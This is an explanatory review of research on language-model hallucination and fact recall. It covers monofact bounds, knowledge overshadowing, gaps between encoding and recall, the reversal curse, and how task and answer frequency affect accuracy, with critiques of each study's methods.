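Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on data whose monofact rate they could control. Their facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more than others to produce training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 100 percent. On these sets they trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. After "Drama", for example, a bigram model can produce any year that followed "Drama" in training, even if that year belongs to another film.

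The share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 percent with no monofacts to about 50 percent when every fact was a monofact. A forecast equal to the monofact rate would therefore have predicted about twice as many errors as occurred. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate, because miscalibration also rose with the monofact rate. Models that looked at more of the preceding items hallucinated less.

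Miao and Kearns then deliberately changed calibration by giving extra weight to some training statements, which makes the model overconfident about them. In one set of 5,000 statements, upweighting 312 (about 6 percent) halved the rate of false statements in some cases. Miao and Kearns describe the monofact rate as fixed, since the original training set did not change.

A statement that is counted twice is no longer a monofact, but this effect is too small to explain the result. If all 5,000 statements were monofacts and 312 of them now counted twice, the monofact rate would fall from 100 to 88 percent. On the trend above, errors would then drop from about 50 to 44 percent, whereas halving them means a drop to 25 percent. Most of the improvement must come from a shift in which statements the model generates. A model can make fewer errors by repeating familiar facts more often, without learning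 anything more about obscure ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned larger models, training existing models further on 10,000 invented biographies. They repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times late in the training of T5-small, an older Google model, at a monofact rate of 28 percent. Hallucination in freely written text fell by roughly 40 percent, while accuracy on direct prompts stayed about the same. In two versions of GPT-2, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, while repeating them early reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

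Error rates can therefore differ greatly for the same counts, depending on the kind of model and when it sees the repeated examples. Miao and Kearns considered treating the bound as an equation with fitted coefficients, but the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets.

### When one fact crowds out another

Under the monofact bound, a fact mentioned three times counts as safe, even if the corpus contains many similar statements that point to a different answer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this competition. In one of its examples, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" has overshadowed "singer".

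To measure this, they compare two groups of training statements that share some of their wording but have different answers. Let R be the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability that it gives the common answer to the common question, where it is correct. R is 0 if the rare question never triggers the common answer, and 1 if the model treats both questions alike. Zhang and colleagues report three relationships:

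R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀).

P is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. L is the length of the question divided by the length of its distinctive part, so a seven-token question with one distinctive token has an L of 7. S is the model's size. The other symbols are fitted constants.

The researchers fitted the lines by training models on sentences of random tokens, so they knew every count exactly. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, changing one variable at a time. They then used the fitted lines to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, such as descriptions of invented events, with five set in Dubai for every one set in Istanbul. The predictions were off by 8 percent on average, so if the true value was 0.50, a typical prediction would be 0.46 or 0.54.

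This is a more demanding test than fitting a curve to known errors, because the constants came from different data. But the test used small datasets in which the researchers set the ratios themselves. They also probed OLMo and counted mentions in its corpus, but present only five prompts, all of which produced errors. In one, OLMo answered "Albert Einstein" when asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for relativity. The more common condition outnumbered the rarer one by only 1.6 to 1 in that case and 22 to 1 in another. Without prompts that OLMo answered correctly, these examples cannot show whether the ratio predicts errors.

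The law also cannot hold for all ratios. If R is 0.3 when P is 5 and 0.5 when P is 25, each further fivefold increase in P adds 0.2, so R would reach 1 when P is about 1,400. Beyond that, the model would give the common answer more readily to the wrong question than to the right one. Larger models had more overshadowing in these experiments, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly. Size may help a model store rare facts and also strengthen the common associations that overshadow them, but neither formula shows which effect will be larger on a real corpus.

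*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* turns the same idea of competition into a formula for a single question. If the prompt presents two candidates and does nothing to change their relative weight, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly

π(wrong item, its task) / π(right item, its task),

where π is the prior weight, or share of occurrences, from the paper's framework. A wrong pairing four times as common as the right one would then win about 80 percent of the time.

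The paper tests the idea with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, in which one detail rules out one of the two. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made errors on 24 percent of questions when it reasoned little and 6 percent when it reasoned more, although its corpus was the same and the formula has no term for reasoning. Fame did not explain the errors either. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61 percent of questions, and every model did better on those questions than on the rest.

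The paper suggests that more specific associations are responsible, such as those between a scientist and an award. That may be right, but nobody has counted these associations in the models' corpora, so the formula has not yet predicted the errors, only explained them after the fact.

### Unseen statements that turn out to be true

The monofact bound treats nearly everything outside the corpus as false. Scientific discoveries are also outside the corpus, at least when a model first proposes them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, therefore drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They add a "frontier" of candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. For the model's statements on this frontier,

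α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β).

If every candidate statement has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one hallucination for each discovery. With more monofacts, the model puts more probability on unseen statements, so both hallucinations and discoveries can become more common.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models on known materials, with monofact rates from 0 to 100 percent, and tested whether they could propose materials that entered a database later. The number of successes rose steadily with the monofact rate, including when the researchers held the variety of the training data constant and in a second experiment on DNA sequences. When they tested one of the models on materials from the same period as its training data, discoveries and hallucinations both increased. The pattern disappeared after three or five passes through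 the data in the final stage of training, when calibration error had begun to rise with the monofact rate. The count had also mattered less for the film facts once calibration changed.

The monofact rate in these experiments also depended on how a monofact was defined. For materials, it was a set of chemical elements that appeared in only one training example, even though the same elements can form several materials. For DNA, it was a 200-base sequence that shared no more than 150 bases with any other example, and a different threshold would have changed the rate.

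### From a class of facts to a single fact

Kalai and Vempala also give a version of their bound for separate classes of facts, so birthdays and article titles can each have their own monofact rate and minimum error rate. The bound doesn't apply to individual facts, because the proof assumes that nothing distinguishes one unseen statement from another.

Someone with access to the corpus could sometimes predict errors better without a formula. If a person's birthday is nowhere in the corpus, a model that has to answer can only guess, and will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. Zero is the only count that predicts individual failures almost perfectly, provided the fact is arbitrary. A count of zero is also hard to verify, so Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with that count.

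The bound gives no prediction for a birthday that appears once or five times, because an ideal memorizer would get it right. The small models that Lu and Zhang trained rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, so a real model can make many errors on facts that add nothing to the bound. The overshadowing law does cover such facts, and it predicts which wrong answer the model will give. But R is a rate, fitted to averages over many sets of statements. If R is 0.5 and the model always answers the common question correctly, it will give the common answer to half of the rare questions. The ratio of counts is the same for all the rare questions, so it can't be used to tell which ones the model will get wrong.

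## Facts a model has stored but cannot retrieve

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never encoded the fact or because it has trouble recalling it. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer less accurately about facts that the corpus mentions less often. People usually attribute such errors to a failure to learn the fact, but either explanation could produce this trend. Telling them apart requires separate tests for encoding and recall.

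### Separate tests for encoding and recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ran both tests on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, the researchers gave each model the start of the article, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", to continue. Models trained as assistants may continue the text sensibly without naming him, so a second encoding test replaced the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist.

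To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two asked who the bassist was, and the other two were reverse questions asking which band Paterson had formed with the three musicians. In each pair, one question was close to Wikipedia's wording and the other was worded more as an ordinary user would ask it.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. A model passes a question if it gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and as recalled only if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon's team ran the recall questions with and without thinking, in which a model writes intermediate text before its answer. They didn't allow thinking in the encoding tests, because a model might then work out the fact from other facts.

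GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly 25 to 33 percent when they answered without thinking. The table gives the percentage of facts in each of four groups. Gemma3 is a family of smaller open models from Google.

| Model | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
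| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemma3-1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.7 |

By these numbers, missing facts account for about 7 percent of Gemini-3-Pro's failures when it answers without thinking, and 86 percent of Gemma3-1B's. The usual conclusion is therefore about right for a very small model and mostly wrong for a very strong one. The models that Kandpal and colleagues tested are older and weaker than Gemini-3-Pro, so they may well have lacked a larger share of the facts they got wrong.

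### Why rare facts still fail more often

Calderon and colleagues also compared rare facts, from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. When answering without thinking, it recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded rare facts and 84.6 percent of the encoded popular ones. The gap was 5 points in encoding and 21 points in recall. Among strong models, the recall gap often exceeded 25 points.

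Together, the two rates mean that Gemini-3-Pro recalled about 60 percent of all the rare facts and 84 percent of the popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, and recalled the additional facts at its usual rate for rare facts, its score on rare facts would have risen by about 3 points. If it had instead recalled the rare facts it did encode as often as the popular facts it had encoded, the score would have risen by about 20 points.

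Frequency, or at least popularity, still predicts which facts these models will get wrong. But assuming that the errors come from missing facts leads to the wrong remedy. A larger model or corpus mainly helps with facts the model has not encoded, and for Gemini-3-Pro those are about one in twenty of the rare facts.

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly recall, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest. For example, thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

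Thinking helps models answer questions like "Who was the bassist?", which take no reasoning, and it is unclear why. Calderon's team favors the explanation that writing about the band's early history recreates something like the context in which the model originally learned the fact. Another possibility is that the model infers the answer from related facts. The low recovery rate for facts that were not encoded is weak evidence against this, since a model that lacks a fact probably lacks the related ones too. Thinking might also just make the answers more varied, so that some of the eight happen to be right. The team rejects this for the models trained to think, because their correct answers became more consistent. However, when the team only prompted the Gemma3 models to reason step by step, the three larger ones more often got at least one answer right but were less often right consistently.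 The benefit may therefore depend on how developers trained the model.

More text could still improve recall if it presents known facts in new ways. For example, Calderon and colleagues suggest adding generated questions and answers to the pretraining data. That would put each fact in more documents, but the variety might matter more than the number of documents.

### How much depends on the definitions

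In the study, a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two encoding tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall questions. These rules alone can create a gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing any question, whether or not it sees the article, and its results on different questions are independent. It would meet the encoding rule for 99 percent of facts but the recall rule for only 66 percent. This would look like a serious recall problem even though seeing the article made no difference.

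The same rules can exaggerate the effect of popularity on recall. If the chance of passing were 95 percent for popular facts and 90 percent for rare ones, the gap would be 16 percentage points in recall but less than 1 point in encoding.

In real results, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, which makes the artificial gap smaller. Even so, some of the reported gap almost certainly comes from the rules. Under a more lenient definition of recall that ignores the reverse questions, GPT-5's failures drop from 35 percent to 17 percent of the facts it had encoded. That is still a lot of facts, but the comparison is still between one success out of two and two out of two.

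The encoding test could also pass a model on facts it hasn't stored, because a passage of about a hundred words may help it guess. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and Gemma3-1B, which saw the same passages, passed for only 14 percent of the facts. When they raised the passing grade from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires all eight answers to be correct, the strongest models still passed for nearly all facts. Luck cannot explain that result, but a strong model might consistently infer some answers from the passage.

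The restriction to Wikipedia matters more. Developers value Wikipedia and are likely to give it priority in their training data, and other websites copy it. The facts also come from the most prominent part of each article. Even the "rare" facts belong to subjects that have a Wikipedia page with an opening of at least 50 words. A birthday that appears once, in a local newspaper, is much rarer. Lu and Zhang's small models seldom learned facts that rare, and the Wikipedia results don't suggest that GPT-5 has encoded 95 percent of them.

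### Facts that appear in only one direction

A model can also be trained many times on a fact stated in one order and still be unable to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". In 30 of the facts the description always came before the name, and in another 30 the name always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model (175 billion parameters) on new questions.

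| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the prompt described a person whose name had come before the description in training, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. Adding other invented people whose facts appeared in both orders did not help, nor did increasing the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000. The failure is not one of logic, because models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

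The relevant document count cannot predict this result, because the same thirty documents mention both Hawthorne and "Abyssal Melodies" for either question. Counting each order separately would do better. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical when the training data contained both orders. The reversal curse is therefore compatible with a frequency explanation based on order-specific counts.

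Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in real facts. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79 percent of the time. For example, it named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. They then took the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs and asked for the child of each parent. GPT-4 succeeded 33 percent of the time, even though it had ten attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer.

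This comparison is less controlled than the one with invented people. The training corpus is unknown, and the reverse questions start from a much more obscure person, so ordinary rarity could explain part of the drop. GPT-4's post-training may also have made it less likely to identify private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern, so this is less likely to be the main cause.

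Newer models have less trouble with reverse questions. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, 12 of 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but GPT-5 still recalled 74 percent of the facts it had encoded, compared with 82.9 percent when asked directly. Thinking reduced this gap from 9 points to 2. A web-sized corpus probably states many facts in both orders, as Berglund's team had expected.

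A fair reverse question must also have a single answer, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping two names does not guarantee one. For instance, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so Calderon's team added the director's name when asking which film premiered there.

Researchers have also reduced the reversal curse in small models by training them differently. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a billion-parameter model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50 percent by changing its training data. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that reduce the curse and found that a model answers reverse questions only if training makes it predict the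 entity it will later have to name. The measurements suggest that even then the model stores the two directions as separate entries.

If large models do the same, Calderon's team may have misclassified some failures. Their encoding tests always require the model to name the bassist, never the band, so a model that passes them and fails the reverse question may never have stored the reverse association. The researchers counter that in multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. But the options include the band's name, so a model can start from "Love and Money", retrieve its bassist in the usual direction, and match that name to the one in the question. The multiple-choice results therefore do not show that the model has stored the reverse association.

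### False answers about famous subjects

More mentions can also accompany errors in which a model answers with something often mentioned alongside the subject. For example, a model whose training data often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama lived and worked in Chicago, but he was born in Honolulu.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are in two open models, using 12,293 facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to later ones, from the subject's tokens. This kept the model from using what it had stored about the subject, such as Obama. They then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they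 classified the error as one built on an association with the subject. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B in percent, with popularity measured by page views.

| Answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 52 |
| Wrong, built on an association | 1 | 14 |
| Wrong, without a strong association | 94 | 34 |

Overall, errors became much rarer as popularity increased, as the usual frequency explanation predicts. But errors based on associations rose from 1 to 14 percent of answers, and from about 1 percent to 29 percent of all errors. The model needs a good deal of text about Obama to make these errors, so a lack of such text does not explain them.

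Popularity also doesn't help distinguish errors built on associations from correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, it scored 0.48 for these errors, compared with 0.87 for errors without a strong association. Training Llama-3-8B to decline questions that lead to association-based errors did not work well either. After training, the model declined only 33 percent of new questions of this kind, compared with 82 percent when it was trained and tested on errors without a strong association.

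The 14 percent figure depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so some errors in the last row of the table probably draw on real associations too. Cheang and colleagues also measured associations inside the model rather than counting co-occurrences in its corpus. Frequent co-occurrence plausibly produced these associations, given what Elazar's team found in BERT, but this experiment does not test that.

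### The same fact in different words

Asking about the same fact in different words separates its frequency from its recall more directly. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B-chat in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. But it completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with a statement that the field was not clear from the biographical information provided. As with David Guetta's two names, the number of documents cannot explain the difference.

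The researchers also converted the model's state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. The right answer ranked first in at least one layer in 78 percent of cases where the model answered correctly, but in only 31 percent of cases where it did not. In that 31 percent, later layers suppressed the right answer.

Jiang and colleagues found no significant link between a subject's popularity and the type of error, which could be a wrong entity, an uncertain reply or something irrelevant. But their sample of about 200 errors had roughly 50 from each of four popularity bands, so it cannot show whether errors are more common for obscure subjects. In a separate analysis, they found that recall failures were more common for less popular facts, though the correlation was weak. A single correct answer could also be a lucky guess, particularly for relations with few possible answers, such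 as a football player's position.

These results are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues, who compared overall success rates and found no significant difference between their two styles of question in 104 comparisons. Two wordings can have the same success rate while the model fails on different facts under each.

### Removing token frequency from the final step

Frequency might also cause errors at the final step, when a model has the right answer ready but chooses a more common word because common words start with an advantage. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* by editing the internal state from which a model chooses the first token of its answer.

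This state is a list of numbers, or vector, h. Each token v in the vocabulary has its own vector w(v), and its score is the product h · w(v). The token with the highest score wins. To find a direction related to frequency, Ruscio and Thompson added up the vectors of ordinary word tokens, weighting each by how much more or less frequent than average it was in a sample of Wikipedia text:

r = Σ (f(v) − f̄) w(v),

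where f(v) is the frequency of token v and f̄ is the average. After scaling r to length 1, they replaced h with h − (h · r)r, which removes everything in the state that points along r. As a control, they made a change of the same size in a random direction.

They removed the frequency direction in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions the models had failed. This made the correct first token the most likely one in 1.7 to 5.4 percent of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 percent for the random change. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, it did so in 0.7 to 1.1 percent of failures, which was no better than the random change.

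Two results gave some reason to expect more. Across the eight models, the average internal state scored the winning wrong token above the right one in 67 to 82 percent of failures, and its token scores correlated with token frequency at 0.50 to 0.57. But the first result partly reflects how the researchers selected the comparison, because they used only wrong tokens that had won, and tokens that the average state scores highly are more likely to win.

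The right answer lost because its own score was too low. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the right token's score to a level typical of the model's successful answers, it won in 83 to 92 percent of failures across the eight models. Lowering the wrong token's score to a level typical of losing tokens recovered only 3 to 8 percent. Raising the right token's score produced the full correct answer in only 31 to 38 percent of failures, because most answers have more than one token. This edit is not a remedy, since it requires knowing the right answer, and it does little to explain why the score was low.

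For these models, the experiment makes it unlikely that a general preference for common tokens in the final step causes most errors. It does not rule out the more familiar explanation that the corpus mentioned the fact too rarely, because a rare fact can involve common tokens. "San" is a common token even if only one document states that a particular chemist was born in San Diego. A rare fact might leave the right answer with weak support long before the final step, and removing r would not strengthen that support.

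In many of these failures, the fact may be missing from the model. Ruscio and Thompson used three methods to check whether the right token stood out from similar wrong answers in the middle layers. Across the eight models, each method detected this in 23 to 43 percent of failures, but all three detected it in only 10 to 16 percent.

Other failures have a different cause. Of 500 questions, each model answered between 18 and 45 correctly in one layout but incorrectly in another, for example with "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". The researchers copied the model's internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network. This recovered the right first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, while copying from a different question recovered it in at most 12 percent. The model had what it needed to answer these questions,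 but some prompt layouts kept it from doing so.

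## Rare tasks and improbable answers

Models make more errors when a task is rare or its right answer is improbable as a piece of text, even if the task only requires applying a rule. Reversing a list of words is one such task, since anyone who knows the rule can apply it to any list, including one that nobody has written down. The effect of frequency is less surprising for facts such as a person's birthday, which a model can give only if its training data contained it.

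### Common numbers in arithmetic

Early evidence came from arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public corpus on which the open model GPT-J-6B trained. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 35.9 percent right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than among the rarest tenth. Even the rare numbers appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

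Frequency probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The most common numbers below 100 are likely to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 takes fewer steps than multiplying by 67. Comparing neighboring numbers is fairer, and the model still did more than 20 points better with 24 than with the less common 23. But that is a single pair, and 24 may be easier for other reasons. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

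Razeghi and colleagues also found a task where frequency made no difference. With eight examples in the prompt, the model converted decades to years with 99.6 percent accuracy and did equally well on common and rare combinations of number and unit. When it converted years to months, its accuracy was 45.4 percent, and it scored 55 points higher on common combinations than on rare ones. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and the model may have learned that rule well enough for frequency to stop mattering. The researchers add that they may have counted the wrong thing for the decades task.

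### Weaknesses that follow from the training problem

Razeghi's team started from counts and looked for a correlation. McCoy and colleagues instead asked what problem developers train a language model to solve, and where a good solution to that problem would be a handicap. They call this the teleological approach. Researchers have long used it to study animals. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, are birds that bury seeds and dig them up months later, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory. In tests of spatial memory, they outperform scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds.

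For a language model, the problem is predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy's team set post-training aside because pretraining is much longer, and conjectured that pretraining does more to shape a model. From this they derived three predictions:

- A model will be more accurate on a common task than on a rare one of the same complexity.
- It will be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer.
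- It will sometimes be more accurate when the input is a probable piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

All three are comparisons. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, not that models cannot do rare tasks.

The second prediction is the least obvious, and it follows from Bayes' rule. For an input x and a possible answer y,

P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x).

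P(y) is the output probability of y, also called the prior. P(x | y), the likelihood, is how probable the input x would be if y were the answer. P(x) is the same for every answer, so the most probable answer has the largest product of likelihood and prior.

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". If the input is "bjy", the likelihood is 1 for "owl" and 0 for "own". The product of prior and likelihood is therefore 0 for "own", however common the word is, so the prior makes no difference.

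A trained model only approximates these likelihoods, however. Suppose it has in effect learned 0.9 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", and the word comes at the end of a sentence about people building a bridge of their own, where "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl". Then

P(own | x) / P(owl | x) = (0.01 / 0.9) · 1,000 ≈ 11.

The model would favor the wrong word by 11 to 1, even though the cipher text supports the right one by 90 to 1. If the two words were equally probable in the sentence, evidence this strong would almost always lead to the right answer.

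The other two predictions concern how accurately the model learns the likelihood. In a later version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain that a model sees few examples of a rare task and so learns the task's likelihoods less accurately, which gives the prior more influence. A rare input can have the same effect, but only if the model has not learned a rule that covers new inputs.

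The argument describes the problem a model has to solve, and McCoy's team does not claim that models compute a likelihood and a prior. It predicts the direction of an effect but not its size, because it does not specify how inaccurate the likelihood will be. McCoy's team acknowledges in the 2024 version that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to output probability, so confirming the predictions would not show that next-word prediction in particular is responsible.

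### Common and rare versions of a task

Shift ciphers are a good way to test the effect of task frequency because all 25 shifts follow the same rule. McCoy and colleagues searched C4 for mentions of each shift and checked the results by hand. A shift of 13 was by far the most common, because people use it in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. The next most common were 1, the simplest example, and 3, which Julius Caesar used.

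They then gave GPT-4 100 encoded news sentences at each shift, along with the shift and an example. It decoded 82 percent correctly at a shift of 1, 76 percent at 3 and about 50 percent at 13, but fewer than 3 percent at each of the other 22 shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 percent at 13 and none at any other shift. The number of counting steps cannot explain this pattern, since GPT-4 decoded only 2 percent at a shift of 2, which takes less counting than a shift of 3.

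These counts predict individual failures far better than counts of documents about a fact do. A prediction that GPT-4 would fail on every sentence with one of the 22 rarer shifts would have been right for more than 97 percent of those sentences.

McCoy's team compared common and rare versions of several other tasks. One was Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". For the rare version, the researchers invented a variant that adds "uv" instead. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

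| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into the "uv" version | 39 | 13 |
| Join the first letters of words | Join the second letters | 76 | 3 |
| Compute (9/5)x + 32 | Compute (7/5)x + 31 | 33 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort in reverse alphabetical order | 80 | 32 |

The two tasks in each pair may not be equally complex. Sorting into reverse alphabetical order might be harder whatever the corpus contains, since people also find it harder to recite the alphabet backward. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 sort numbers as well. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as its reverse, but ascending and descending order have similar counts, at 21,562 and 31,378. GPT-4 scored 82 percent for ascending order and 80 percent for descending, so reversing an order is probably not difficult in itself. The control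 is imperfect, though, because knowing the alphabet well in one direction may not help much in the other, whereas anyone who can tell that 9 is larger than 7 can sort numbers either way.

The two formulas give different outputs for the same inputs, so one formula's answers might have been more probable as text. When McCoy and colleagues chose inputs for each formula so that the outputs matched, GPT-4 scored 44 percent on the temperature formula and still 0 on the other.

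GPT-4 also did better on the temperature formula when the prompt mentioned that it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. This test used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of 10, which excluded 99.8 percent of the conversions in a sample of C4, so memorized conversions are a less likely explanation. The model's skill seems tied to the setting in which people usually use the formula. But accuracy also rose, though by less, when the extra sentence only told the model to return an answer based on an input, and task frequency does not explain that gain.

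Versions of Pig Latin that people use allow a finer comparison, because they differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. The team found 68 examples of "way" in the Pile, 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay", and added "say", which had none. GPT-4's accuracy in translating into these versions ranged from 23 to 42 percent and rose with their frequency. Frequency had no significant effect on accuracy in translating back to English, where the model only has to remove the ending.

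In all these tests the researchers varied the task but did not change the training corpus. Retraining a model on a changed corpus, for example one with many more messages encoded with a shift of 12, would give stronger evidence about whether frequency causes the difference.

### Probable and improbable answers

To test output probability, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some of the words to make less probable versions, then shuffled those to make very improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" For the task of joining first letters, they instead varied how common the resulting word was. Within each task, only the probability of the correct answer changed. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on the most and least probable answers.

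| Task | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83 | 28 |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of words | 76 | 67 |

The cipher also allows an unusually clean comparison, because encoding and decoding are the same operation. Both shift each letter by 13, and the alphabet has 26 letters, so doing it twice restores the message. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and encoded only 21 percent. The answer is normal English when it decodes and a random-looking string of letters when it encodes. Reversing a list is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97 percent on it when the answer was a normal sentence and 86 percent when the answer was a reversed one.

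The result for articles is harder to interpret because the input and the answer share most of their words, so an improbable answer usually comes with an improbable input. McCoy's team therefore tried four versions of the task, all based on ordinary sentences. GPT-4 scored 62 and 83 percent on the two that required a grammatical answer, and 57 and 5 percent on the two that required an ungrammatical one. This supports the prediction, but the large differences within each pair mean that something besides output probability matters.

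As with facts, a big difference in average accuracy does not always help predict individual answers. Suppose someone has 100 cipher messages with probable answers and 100 with very improbable ones, and predicts that GPT-4 will get all of the first group right and all of the second wrong. With the accuracies in the table, 69 percent of these predictions would be correct, compared with 68 percent if they always predicted failure. For swapping articles, the same method would be correct about 90 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for always predicting failure.

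Output probability also affects counting. When McCoy and colleagues asked models how many words a list contained, accuracy peaked at numbers that are common in text, such as multiples of 10. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the frequency of the right number and 0.70, in absolute value, with its size. To separate frequency from size, the researchers picked numbers at least twice as common as any of their four nearest neighbors. Accuracy was much higher on these numbers than on the neighbors, although both groups had the same average size.

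A model can be more accurate on lists of 30 items without counting them more carefully. If it answered "30" for every list of 28 to 32 words, it would always be right about lists of 30 and wrong about the others. The frequency of an answer may therefore determine which lists the model gets right without affecting how well it counts.

### Predicting the wrong answer

The idea that models replace the right answer with a more famous one had mixed success on factual questions. McCoy and colleagues made a more specific prediction for ciphers. They took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely word that differed by at most two letters, and encoded the result by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. If output probability matters, a model decoding these sentences should tend to restore the original word.

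When decoding text that contained an unlikely word, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replaced it with a more likely one more often than they gave the correct answer. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and turned "otters" into "others" and "chanted" into "changed". This strongly supports the view that models favor probable text, because the researchers knew in advance which wrong answer to look for. They suspect that people would often make the same substitutions, which are useful when the unlikely word is a typing error.

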